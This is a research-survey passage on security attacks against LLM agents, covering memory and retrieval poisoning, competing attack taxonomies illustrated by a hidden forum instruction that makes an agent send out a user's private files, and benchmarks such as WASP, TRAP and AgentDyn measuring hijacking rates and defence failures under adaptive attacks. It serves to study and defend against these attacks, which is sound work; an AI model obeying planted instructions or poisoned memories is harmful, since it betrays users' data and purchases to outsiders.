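An agent may not believe a poisoned document even when its search returns one. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested security agents on 11 hacking challenges, using false write-ups of how to solve them. The agents rejected some of the false claims even when the researchers placed the write-up directly in their context. Much depended on whether an agent had access to evidence that could refute the claim. Newer models resisted some claims that had fooled older ones but still had trouble challenging others. Schlichtkrull's research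 agents could not look anything up, so they were much less able to refute a false claim than an agent that can test the claim on the system it is working on.

### Planting records in an agent's memory

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presented an early attack on agents' stored records. The attacker writes a few records directly into the store, and these take effect when a user's instruction contains a particular trigger phrase. The researchers tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, running on GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.

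The paper's abstract reports an average success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the data poisoned. The detailed results are weaker. The search returned only poisoned records in 81.2% of tests, but the attack achieved its final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6%. In the health-records test, the researchers planted 2 records among about 700, or nearly 0.3% of the total. Without the trigger, the agents performed almost as well as before the attack. The attack is also hard to carry out, because the attacker needs write access to the store and a way to get the trigger into someone else's request.

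*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that has neither requirement. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. The attacker's queries lead the agent to produce and save misleading records, which it retrieves when another user later asks about the same subject. Someone who asks for one patient's prescription might then receive another patient's.

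The researchers tested shopping, health-records and question-answering agents on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, they planted a record in 98.2% of attempts, and 76.8% of later test queries produced the result the attacker wanted. Harmless records sometimes made the attack less effective. On one set of health records, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100, though in two other settings it stayed above 80%.

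This attack doesn't fit neatly into NIST's distinction between direct and indirect attackers. The attacker plants the record as a legitimate user but is an outsider to the person the record harms. The attack also depends on users sharing the agent's memory, so an agent with a separate memory for each user is much less exposed unless the attacker takes over someone's account.

### From a saved record to a changed action

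Pulipaka and colleagues' attacker has no account on the victim's system and controls only a document that the user gives the assistant. The attack succeeds if the assistant saves the false memory, a later session retrieves it, and the model acts on it. If each stage has an indicator that equals 1 for success and 0 for failure, the whole attack succeeds when

$$I_{\text{inj}} \cdot I_{\text{ret}} \cdot I_{\text{use}} = 1.$$

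They measured the stages separately on six models, using 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about matters such as the user's preferences and beliefs, and 91.5% of those meant to change how the assistant uses tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of the first kind and 6.5% of the second. The surrounding software explains part of the gap, because GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when it ran in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

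Later sessions retrieved a false memory at least 90% of the time when the user's request was related to it, and at most 18% of the time otherwise. The Brand X note would therefore surface mainly when the user shops for drinks. In related tasks that involved tools, the models acted on a retrieved memory in 60 to 89% of cases. The success rate across all three stages is a better guide to a user's risk, and for those tasks it ranged from 3% to 66%, depending on the model. The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 planted the memory on each site. Because they had chosen attacks that had already worked, this result confirms that real products are vulnerable but doesn't show how often an attack would succeed.

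The design of an agent's memory also affects how well these attacks work. Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES saved the attacker's content in 67% of test cases and OpenClaw in 34%. Of the saved entries, 65% influenced a later session in HERMES and 17% in OpenClaw. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it calls a search tool. The largest gap in saving was for invented facts that contained no command, which HERMES saved in 64.5% of cases and OpenClaw in 8.3%.

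*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single poisoned tool result through five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna. In the basic test, four of the systems stored some form of the poison in nearly every run, but it changed the agent's behaviour in only 8 to 21% of later tasks. Counting only how often the poison was stored would have greatly overstated the harm.

They also distinguished persistence, where the agent retrieves the original poisoned entry, from propagation, where the poison has spread to other entries in later sessions. An agent that acts on a poisoned memory may save a record of what it did, and that record also contains the poison. In A-MEM, a system of linked notes, about 40% of the sessions that retrieved any poison retrieved at least one of these later entries.

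The attack was weaker when the memory already held harmless material. When the researchers first loaded about 50 past conversations, the poison affected fewer later tasks in all five systems, and no more than 5.3% in any of them. In one system, Letta, it affected none. But the task sequences were long, and in another system, Memora, 45% of them still included at least one affected task.

### The lifecycle from insertion to recovery

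*Agents of Chaos*, the taxonomy with eight classes of attack, also divides an attack into six stages. Applied to the Brand X example, they are:

1. Insertion: the attacker puts the claim about the user's taste on a marketing page.
2. Exposure and selection: the assistant opens the page.
3. Interpretation and planning: the assistant takes the claim as a fact about its user.
4. Activation and action: the claim leads the assistant to choose Brand X.
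5. Persistence and propagation: the claim stays in memory and may spread to new entries.
6. Detection, containment and recovery: someone notices the false preference, limits its effects and cleans the memory.

A poisoned memory follows a slightly different order. The Brand X claim has to persist before it can affect a purchase, and it goes through selection and interpretation twice, first as text on a page and later as a note in memory. The effect is therefore delayed, and a safety test that ends with the first session would miss it. This delay is typical of attacks on stored content. Of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval that *Agents of Chaos* lists, 31 take effect when the agent retrieves or recalls the poisoned material.

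### Recording sources and reviewing writes

Dash and colleagues propose recording where each memory came from, so that an agent can give less weight to entries from untrusted sources or quarantine them. The Brand X note would then list the marketing page as its source, and the assistant could ask the user before relying on it. They did not test this proposal. Summaries would make sources difficult to track, because a single sentence may combine what the user said with what a web page said, and prompts for summarising a session typically don't include an instruction to keep the two apart.

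A system can also review what the agent is about to save, but existing work offers limited help. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), defences have mostly targeted attacks in which the attacker can reach the memory store or the agent directly, such as AgentPoison and Dong and colleagues' method. Dash and colleagues tested four ordinary prompt injection detectors on attacks that arrive in outside content. The best caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as an explicit command, but only 43% of those that resembled legitimate facts or past experience.

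Pulipaka and colleagues instead instructed the models not to form memories from outside content. With their most refined instructions, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of the false preferences and beliefs, down from 95%, but it saved 64.6% when they revised the attack to get around the instructions. The revised attack still failed every time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stricter screening can also block legitimate use. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any potentially risky query to one health-records agent, it flagged 123 of 135 attack queries but also 34 of 50 harmless ones.

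Some poisoned records look harmless when the agent saves them and cause harm only when combined with other records or when a later condition is met. *MemPoison* (2026) found that defences applied when records are saved became much less effective against such attacks. The system therefore needs to check memories again when it retrieves them.

Defences for document collections often work at that later point. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a detector that looks for suspicious patterns in the search scores. It intercepted 59 of 60 bad answers when there was one poisoned passage, but none when there were five and most of what the agent retrieved was poisoned. They also tested a version of TrustRAG, which filters passages and tries to resolve conflicts between them. On 100 questions, it removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses, but that answer appeared in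 20 others. In 14 of the 20 responses where it appeared, the model mentioned it only to question or reject it, so an automatic search for the attacker's words made the defence look less effective than it was.

### Tracing a bad answer and removing its source

If a user reports a wrong answer, the operator can try to find the document that caused it. Zhang and colleagues' tool, RAGOrigin, ranks the documents in the collection by similarity to the user's question and divides them into groups the size of a normal search result. It gives the model the question with each group in turn, starting with the most similar, and stops when the groups that reproduce the wrong answer no longer outnumber those that don't. This usually leaves a few dozen candidates. Checking only the texts the agent originally retrieved could miss poisoned ones ranked just below them, which would move up once the operator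 deleted the first batch.

RAGOrigin then gives each candidate text $u$ a responsibility score:

$$\mathrm{RS}(u) = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{ES}}(u) + \overline{\mathrm{SC}}(u) + \overline{\mathrm{GC}}(u)}{3}.$$

ES measures how close the text is to the question in the search system. SC measures how well a second model can predict the question from the text, and GC how well it can predict the wrong answer. The bars mean the tool has put the three measures on a common scale. The tool sorts the scores into two clusters and labels the one with the higher scores as poisoned.

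In tests on seven datasets and fifteen attacks, RAGOrigin identified poisoned texts more accurately than earlier methods, including RAGForensics, which performs poorly when the attacker disguises the link between a text and the wrong answer. But RAGOrigin always produces a cluster of suspect texts, even if the model simply made a mistake, so the operator has to confirm separately that poisoning caused the error. It also depends on an honest user noticing the error. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for influential keywords recurring across the retrieved documents and then checks whether they affected the answer. The detector performed well on three sets of questions and six models.

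Removing the document or memory that started an attack may not be enough. Yang and colleagues' results on propagation mean that an operator must also look for later entries that repeat the poisoned content. Deleting the Brand X note also wouldn't cancel drinks the assistant had already ordered. Little research covers repair and recovery. Of the 452 safeguards in *Agents of Chaos*, 14 repair a compromised system, for example by cleaning its memory, and 2 support recovery after an incident.

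## How published taxonomies classify the same attack

A poisoned memory fits neither of Imperva's categories well, and other researchers divide attacks on agents differently. Some sort attacks by the part of the agent they reach. Others sort them by what makes them work, how far they have progressed or what the attacker gains. Researchers can therefore agree on the facts of an attack and still classify it differently.

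The following case is enough to compare the main taxonomies. A user asks an agent to summarise a forum thread. An outsider has posted an instruction in the thread for the agent to send the user's private files to an outside address. Browsers do not display the instruction, but the agent reads it in the page's code and sends the files.

### Sorting by the part of the agent

Deng and colleagues divide a single agent into perception, brain and action. Perception prepares the user's input and outside material for the model, the brain is the language model that reasons and plans, and action covers the use of tools. They also discuss another group of threats, which arise when the agent interacts with other agents, its memory or its environment. They list both direct and indirect prompt injection under perception, so the forum command would normally go there.

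The attack could also go under action. Deng and colleagues place WIPI, which hijacks agents through prompts on a malicious web page, among the threats from an agent's tools. Their action category includes the observation, the message a tool returns after the agent uses it. The forum page therefore fits under perception as outside context and under action as a tool result.

Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, use the same three layers and add interaction as a fourth. They derived 13 types of vulnerability from a review of 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. They sort by component partly because researchers name attacks inconsistently, and partly so that people who build a component can find the attacks relevant to it.

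Hossain and colleagues put prompt injection under perception because it changes the agent's input before reasoning begins. They put manipulation of the reasoning itself under the brain, for example through small errors that each look plausible but add up to a wrong conclusion. But almost any attack from outside changes the input before reasoning begins, including a false rating in a restaurant's tags. The rule doesn't settle the forum case either, because they also list web pages with malicious instructions under interaction. They classify memory poisoning in two ways as well, under the brain in their tables and under interaction in their text.

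Franklin and colleagues sort traps by which part of the agent's working cycle they target. In addition to perception and reasoning, they have a class for memory and learning, which includes poisoned documents and records. Their class for action covers explicit commands, such as those that get past a model's safeguards, send out private data or make the agent start other agents that serve the attacker. Two more classes, which they describe as more theoretical, cover failures among many agents that react alike and attacks that use an agent to mislead the person supervising it.

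In this scheme, the class of a command can depend on whether people can see it. The forum command falls under perception because the outsider hid it in the page's code, whereas a visible comment that overrides the model's safeguards would fall under action. The forum case also counts as data exfiltration, another type under action, because the agent sends out private files. Franklin and colleagues accept that their classes can overlap and cite WASP, a benchmark for prompt injection against web agents, under both perception and action.

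Their labels are nearly the reverse of Imperva's, since they classify hidden commands as perception attacks and misleading information without an overt command as reasoning attacks. A figure for "perception attacks" would therefore cover largely different cases depending on which definition the researchers used.

*A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into only three groups and traces each to a weakness in how agents are built. External interaction attacks mislead an agent through outside content or tool results, and work because the agent processes instructions and data in the same way. Internal cognitive attacks corrupt an agent's reasoning or memory, which persist between steps and are hard to verify. Multi-agent collaboration attacks exploit agents' trust in each other's messages.

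The forum command is an external interaction attack in this scheme, whether or not people can see it. The false restaurant rating would probably belong in the same group, even though it contains no instruction that the agent could confuse with data. If the agent saved the forum command in its memory and obeyed it a week later, the forum command would also count as an internal cognitive attack.

### Sorting by cause, stage or outcome

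*Agents of Chaos* gives each attack one class according to its decisive cause. It separately records how the attack arrived, what it targeted and what harm it did. It identifies 284 attacks in 98 sources, selected from 186 candidates. Rewording a command or trying it on another model does not count as a new attack. Commands in web pages, emails and documents can also count as one attack if they exploit the same confusion between instructions and data.

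| Class | Decisive cause | Number of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | The agent treats data as instructions | 57 |
| Tools and the action layer | An attacker manipulates a tool's description or interface | 70 |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | The attack depends on poisoned stored content | 34 |
| Multi-agent attacks | The attack depends on communication between agents | 18 |
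| Backdoors | A trigger activates behaviour that someone planted earlier | 19 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | The attack exploits how the agent operates a computer or runs code | 24 |
| Skills and supply chain | The attack depends on a reusable skill, package or similar component | 51 |
| Goals, tasks and planning | The attack manipulates goals, task state or plans in ways that go beyond an ordinary injected command | 11 |

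The forum command belongs to the prompt injection class. Its record would list the web page as the delivery channel and the loss of private files as the impact. If the same command arrived by email, it would stay in the same class with a different delivery channel.

Two people coded the attacks independently. They disagreed, for example, about a backdoor planted in an agent, which took effect when the agent used a tool. One coder called it a tool attack because the harm appeared during tool use, while the other called it a backdoor. The researchers applied the rule and settled on a backdoor because the agent was already compromised before it used the tool.

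Some of the classes still depend partly on where the attacker puts the instruction. The researchers count an instruction in a tool's description as a tool attack because they consider the manipulation of the tool's interface decisive. But as in the forum case, the agent mistakenly treats a piece of text as an instruction. Another researcher could reasonably put both cases under prompt injection and record the tool description as the delivery channel.

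*The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, 2026) classifies attacks by the stage they have reached. In security, a kill chain is the series of steps in an attack. The paper's version starts when an attacker contaminates what the agent perceives, continues as the agent's reasoning becomes corrupted and the attack spreads to other agents, and ends with irreversible effects. The paper places indirect prompt injection in the first phase, called semantic infection.

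The attacker in that phase tries to maximise $p(\text{payload} \in C_t)$, the probability that the planted content enters the agent's context $C_t$ at time $t$. The content must also influence the model's output without being detected. A false rating could meet these conditions, just as a command could. The forum attack moves to the next phase when it changes the agent's goals, beliefs or plans. It involves only one agent, so it skips the phase in which an attack spreads to others. The loss of the files belongs to the final phase.

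OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The first entry is Agent Goal Hijack. *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a guide to the list by the security company Aikido, describes this as an attacker altering an agent's objectives or decision path through malicious text. Fidelis Security quotes OWASP's explanation that an agent "cannot reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from attacker-controlled content". OWASP therefore names the entry after the attack's outcome but explains it by the same cause that Sun and colleagues give for external interaction attacks.

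The forum command fits this entry well, but other schemes classify goal hijacking differently. Hossain and colleagues put goal hijacking under the brain, so the forum command would belong under both perception, because of how it enters, and the brain, because of what it does. The goals class in *Agents of Chaos* excludes cases where an agent simply obeys an injected command.

The schemes also classify real incidents differently. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email, without the user clicking on anything. Fidelis Security presents it as the clearest example of Agent Goal Hijack, while Piccardo and colleagues discuss it under semantic infection, their phase for perception. Franklin and colleagues describe what appears to be the same flaw under data exfiltration, which belongs to action.

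The table applies the rules of each scheme to the forum command.

| Scheme | What decides the category | Where the forum command goes |
|---|---|---|
| Imperva | The channel under attack or the faculty affected | Prompt-based hijacking, delivered through perception hijacking |
| Deng and colleagues | The component where the threat arises | Perception, though they list a similar attack under action |
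| Hossain and colleagues | The layer where the vulnerability arises | Perception, though it also matches an entry under interaction |
| Franklin and colleagues | The component the attacker targets | Perception because the text is hidden, and action because private files leave |
| Sun and colleagues | The structural weakness the attack exploits | External interaction |
| *Agents of Chaos* | The decisive cause | Prompt injection and action hijacking |
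| Piccardo and colleagues | The stage the attack has reached | Semantic infection at first, then later phases |
| OWASP | Mainly the outcome | Agent Goal Hijack |

### False pictures and injected commands

Many of these schemes do not consistently separate attacks that give an agent a command from attacks that mislead it about its surroundings. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), a study of agents in simulated emergencies, separates the two in its account of earlier research. It distinguishes instructions planted in retrieved content from compromised tool outputs that give the agent a false picture of its surroundings.

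The grid below sorts published cases by whether the agent receives a command and whether it forms a false picture of its surroundings. An attack can involve either, both or neither. The grid is original to this report.

| | The attack contains a command | The attack contains no command |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's picture becomes false | Pop-ups that imitate a button and tell the agent to click; the notice that sent Operator to the BBC's website; the email that falsely authorised ChatGPT to process employee profiles | The tag claiming a 4.9 rating; the copied WeChat login screen; the swapped buttons on a security dashboard; the altered data on traffic stops |
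| The agent's picture stays accurate | An instruction in a forum comment, hidden or visible; the instructions in VPI-Bench's messages and emails | A persuasive but true product description; a place in the top row of a shop's page; a fast first offer |

Some of these placements depend on what counts as part of the agent's picture. If that includes who is speaking, the role confusion that Ye and colleagues describe would move many of the commands from the bottom row to the top.

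Qian and colleagues' misdirected tap is hard to place because the agent's picture is accurate when it decides and false when it acts.

Most cases with neither a command nor a false picture are ordinary competition between sellers, which few people would call an attack. The wordless image patches studied in *AgentHijack* are an exception.

Attacks that give the agent a false picture but no command are the hardest to place in the published schemes. The 4.9 tag has no obvious class in *Agents of Chaos* because it contains no instruction for the agent to confuse with data, the platform's listing tool works as designed, and the attack doesn't depend on stored memory. The paper does say that untrusted data can become evidence as well as instructions, so its researchers might count the tag as prompt injection. In Franklin and colleagues' scheme, the tag fits more naturally under reasoning.

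### How the choice of categories changes the counts

Hossain and colleagues searched six databases, screened 743 records to select their 85 papers, and counted how many addressed each layer. Of the 85, 56 (66%) addressed perception, 35 (41%) the brain, 24 (28%) interaction and 4 (4.7%) action. The counts add up to 119 because some papers address more than one layer. Hossain and colleagues conclude that too little research addresses the action layer. They expect the most serious harm there because an agent's actions can be irreversible.

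The size of this imbalance depends heavily on where prompt injection goes. It was the subject of 36 papers, compared with 30 on adversarial inputs, such as slightly altered images, and 16 on jailbreaks. All three types count as perception. Suppose another reviewer moved every prompt injection paper to the brain, on the view that injected commands redirect reasoning. If $A$ is the set of papers on adversarial inputs and $J$ the set on jailbreaks, the number left under perception would be

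$$30 \leq |A \cup J| \leq 46.$$

Perception's share would fall from 66% to between 35% and 54%. The lower limit applies if every jailbreak paper also discusses adversarial inputs, and the upper limit if none does. The brain's share would rise from 41% to between 42% and 84%, depending on how many of the prompt injection papers were already counted under the brain.

The change would be even larger if the reviewer moved all 36 papers to action. The action layer would then have 36 to 40 papers instead of 4, and reclassification alone would eliminate the fourteenfold gap between perception and action. Franklin and colleagues classify some visible commands under action, but not every kind of prompt injection.

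The count of four action papers is also questionable, because Hossain and colleagues cite nine different works under action in their table of vulnerability types. The count may include only papers that focus mainly on that layer. Their counts for specific attacks are better evidence of neglect because they don't depend on how anyone defines a layer. Only three papers covered code injection, in which an attacker inserts harmful code into what the agent runs, and two covered escapes from the isolated environments meant to contain such code.

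Hossain and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience and do not take it as a sign that attacks on perception are more dangerous. Researchers can often test a prompt with only paid access to a model, whereas testing an attack on code execution requires a complete agent with working tools. Early research on language models also concentrated on prompts, and the first test collections covered prompt injection and jailbreaks. Convenience may also help explain why 47 of the papers focus on attacks and only 12 on defences. Just four papers focus on web agents, so the review provides little evidence of how much researchers have studied cases like the forum command.

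One reviewer classified most of the papers. A second reviewer independently classified 15 of them, and the two agreed on the vulnerability in 94% of cases. Hossain and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This statistic adjusts for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

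These figures imply a chance agreement, $p_e$, of about 0.5, which is possible only if a large share of the papers fall into one or two categories, presumably including perception. If the 15 papers had the same mix of layers as the whole review, they would include at most about one action paper. The high kappa is therefore weak evidence that reviewers can reliably recognise papers in the smaller categories. It also doesn't show that the rules are right, because two reviewers who both put prompt injection under perception will agree whether or not it belongs there.

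The counts in *Agents of Chaos* depend on a similar choice. Tool attacks form the largest class, with 70 attacks from 21 papers, while prompt injection has 57 attacks from 38 papers. Across all classes, 33 attacks enter through a tool's description or technical specification and take effect when the agent selects or calls the tool. Moving seven of the tool attacks to prompt injection would make it the largest class.

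The two coders chose the same class for 78.62% of the 159 attacks they could compare (kappa 0.75) and disagreed on the other 34. They also often disagreed about what to count as a separate attack. Of the 367 distinct attacks that at least one of them identified, only 164 appeared on both lists. The researchers resolved these differences by checking the sources against fixed rules, so the final set is consistent, but another team might arrive at different totals. The researchers warn that the counts reflect what people have published, not how common or serious each kind of attack is.

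### Exclusive and overlapping categories

*Agents of Chaos* assigns each attack to only one class because existing names for attacks mix different kinds of information. Some names refer to what carries the attack, such as a prompt or a tool description, while others refer to a cause, such as poisoning, or an effect, such as data theft. Studies that use these names are hard to compare or combine. With single classes, the counts add up to the 284 attacks in the collection, and researchers can see what share each cause accounts for.

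Overlapping categories are less suitable for this purpose. Under Franklin and colleagues' scheme, the forum attack could count under both perception and action. A total for all six classes would then include some attacks twice, and it might change only because researchers had started to report more of each attack's effects.

Franklin and colleagues allow overlap because a single attack may use several mechanisms, often in sequence. For example, a jailbreak may disable a model's safeguards so that a later command can make the agent send out private data. A developer who recorded only the jailbreak might overlook the point where the data left. The entries in OWASP's list also overlap. According to Fidelis Security, the handling of login credentials matters in three of the ten entries, and limiting the reach of a single bad decision matters in four. The overlap does no harm in a list that security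 teams use to decide what to protect.

Piccardo and colleagues follow attacks through phases for a related reason. They argue that existing security models concentrate on isolated software flaws or single injected prompts, and so don't account for how one compromised agent can mislead others that trust it. They illustrate this with an invented case of financial fraud involving several agents. The case shows how an investigator could use the phases, but it doesn't establish that real attacks usually follow them.

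For published research, assigning each attack to one class and recording its other attributes separately offers most of the benefits of both approaches. *Agents of Chaos* first divides an incident with several steps into one or more attacks, then gives each attack a single class, though it can record several targets and impacts per attack. One weakness is that the paper reports coder agreement only for the class, not for the delivery channel, target or impact.

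With such a record, other researchers could reclassify the forum command by layer, outcome or any other property. They couldn't do this if the study had reported only a "perception attack", because they wouldn't know whether the agent had obeyed a command or believed a false page.

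## How vulnerability is tested, and what the results show

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted as success. Suppose an injected command tells an agent to delete its user's software project, and the agent opens the project's settings page, clicks on the wrong things and stops. Some researchers would count this as a successful attack because the agent left its task, while others would count it as a failure because the project is still there.

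### Diverted agents and completed attacks

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured both outcomes in *WASP*. Their benchmark uses working copies of GitLab, where programmers share code, and of a forum like Reddit. The attacker can write posts, comments and reports of software problems, but cannot change a page's layout or anyone else's text. The researchers wrote 21 goals for the attacker, such as deleting a project or changing the user's email address. They paired each goal with two easy user tasks, such as commenting on a post, and tried every pair with two forms of injection, for a total of 84 cases.

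A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the injection had diverted it from the user's task. A program then checked whether the website was in the state the attacker wanted. Depending on the set-up, injections diverted agents in 16.7 to 85.7% of cases, but agents completed the attacker's goal in only 0 to 16.7%. The table gives some of the results.

| Agent | Diverted | Completed the attacker's goal | Completed the user's task under attack |
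|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with page content in tool messages | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o, with a warning in its system prompt | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |

If an agent has to be diverted before it can carry out the attack, the two rates are related by

$$P(\text{goal}) = P(\text{diverted}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{diverted}).$$

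For o1, the percentages correspond to 72 diverted runs and 14 completed attacks, so about one in five diversions achieved the attacker's goal. For GPT-4o without the warning, the figure was one in 27. Evtimov and colleagues call this low completion rate "security through incompetence". They labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand in one set of runs and found that its first action after reading the injection served the attacker in nearly half the cases. Later it sometimes returned to the user's task, and sometimes clicked on unrelated parts of the page even though its reasoning showed that it was trying to carry out the attack.

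Attacks can also rank differently on the two measures. Injections that hid the attacker's goal in a link's address diverted o1 in 97.6% of cases, compared with 73.8% for plain text. But o1 completed the attacker's goal in 9.5% of the cases with links and 23.8% of those with plain text.

Other papers do not always distinguish between these measures. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives 16 to 86% as WASP's "attack success rates" and omits the completion rates. In the abstract of the published version of the WASP paper, Evtimov and colleagues say more carefully that attacks "partially succeed" in up to 86% of cases.

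WASP tested old models, so its low completion rates are poor evidence about agents in late 2026. The o1 model completed only 21% of a set of ordinary website tasks without any attack. An agent that does its user's work better will probably also do an attacker's work better once an injection has diverted it. VPI-Bench used other websites and attacks, and its completion rates already reached 100% for some agents.

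### Counting a single click

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful as soon as the agent clicks a planted button or link. The researchers chose this rule because an agent that starts a harmful task but doesn't finish it may have refused or failed, and language models often misjudge which. They also argue that the click is a security boundary, since the attacker controls everything the agent sees on the next page. The measure is therefore closer to WASP's diversion rate than to its completion rate.

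TRAP uses copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. It combines 18 ordinary tasks with 35 injections, giving 630 cases per model. Each injection pairs a principle of human persuasion, such as authority or social proof, with a known method of manipulating language models.

| Model | Clicked the planted element | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 22% |
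| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 67% |

The six models clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25%. Their individual click rates are easier to interpret alongside benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks it. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest click rate but could complete only about a fifth of the tasks, so some of its apparent resistance may be incompetence. GPT-5 had the lowest click rate and the highest utility, which is much better evidence of resistance. In 639 runs, agents read the injection and then continued to the 35-step limit without finishing, which harms the user but isn't included in the click rate.

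Korgul and colleagues describe their 25% as consistent with an average of 21.5% in AgentDojo, the simulated office environment. The agreement may well be a coincidence, because AgentDojo counts attacks that the agent completes over several steps.

Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker knows more about the user's task. In TRAP, injections that referred to the task succeeded up to nearly six times as often as generic ones. Evtimov and colleagues found a smaller effect in WASP, where injections that named the task diverted Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 50% of cases, compared with 32.1% for generic ones.

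### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Many researchers test a defence with a fixed set of attack texts, often taken from earlier work. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defence and keeps revising the attack until it works. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, fitting their methods to each one. Some methods were automated and others relied on people, including more than 500 participants in an online competition.

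Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though most of the original papers on those defences had reported rates near zero. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that work by changing the prompt, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against the same two defences.

Nasr and colleagues measured these rates for very determined attackers with plenty of computing power, some of whom could inspect the model's internals. They studied whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. A rate of 95% therefore does not predict how often an ordinary scammer would succeed. The rates also can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because the team kept the different tests from the original papers. But the results are a strong reason to discount a near-zero rate that comes only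 from fixed attacks.

Models can also get better at resisting a fixed attack over time. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) suspect that developers have trained many newer models on a widely used attack from AgentDojo. A low success rate might then reflect training on that particular text, and Ye and colleagues expect this kind of resistance to fail against new attacks.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same mismatch across the field. The review collected 78 papers up to October 2025, 37 of them about attacks. Fourteen of those 37 used automated search to find effective attacks, yet existing defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on attacks written by hand.

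### One attempt or many

An attacker who fails can often try again, so the success rate for a single attempt may greatly understate the risk. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the test report released with the model in February 2026, gives rates for both single and repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Because results for the same model varied this much between settings, a rate for Opus 4.6 means little unless the setting is also given.

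If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.178$, the success rate would pass 78.6% after eight attempts if the attempts were independent. The measured rate reached 78.6% only after 200. The attempts were evidently not independent, most likely because attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others. Testers can't reliably calculate a many-attempt rate from a single-attempt rate, so they need to measure both.

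Developers may also report the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The share of scenarios is normally higher, and it is more relevant to someone who needs to know whether a persistent attacker will eventually succeed.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Wang and colleagues consider the lack of context-dependent tasks the most important gap in benchmarks. In these tasks, the user has authorised the agent to let what it observes along the way determine its actions. The agent might have to follow a configuration file, or do one thing if the answer in an email is yes and another if it is no. Most benchmarks instead use tasks that the user's request specifies completely. On such tasks, a defence that shuts out outside content blocks the attacks and loses little useful work, so it looks better than it is.

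One AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file. The agent can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it opens anything. Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan along the way, so a defence that made the agent fail all six would lower utility by at most about 6 percentage points.

The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks in online shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 combinations of a task with an attack. Each task requires the agent to adapt its plan and to follow at least one legitimate instruction it encounters along the way, such as a notice to log in before paying. The attacker can write only where an outsider plausibly could, for example in a web page's advertising banner. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

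The table shows results for agents running on GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a model in its own right.

| Defence | What it does | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text in the prompt | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | Screens outside text with a detector | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
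| ProtectAI | Screens outside text with a detector | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | Limits the agent's tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
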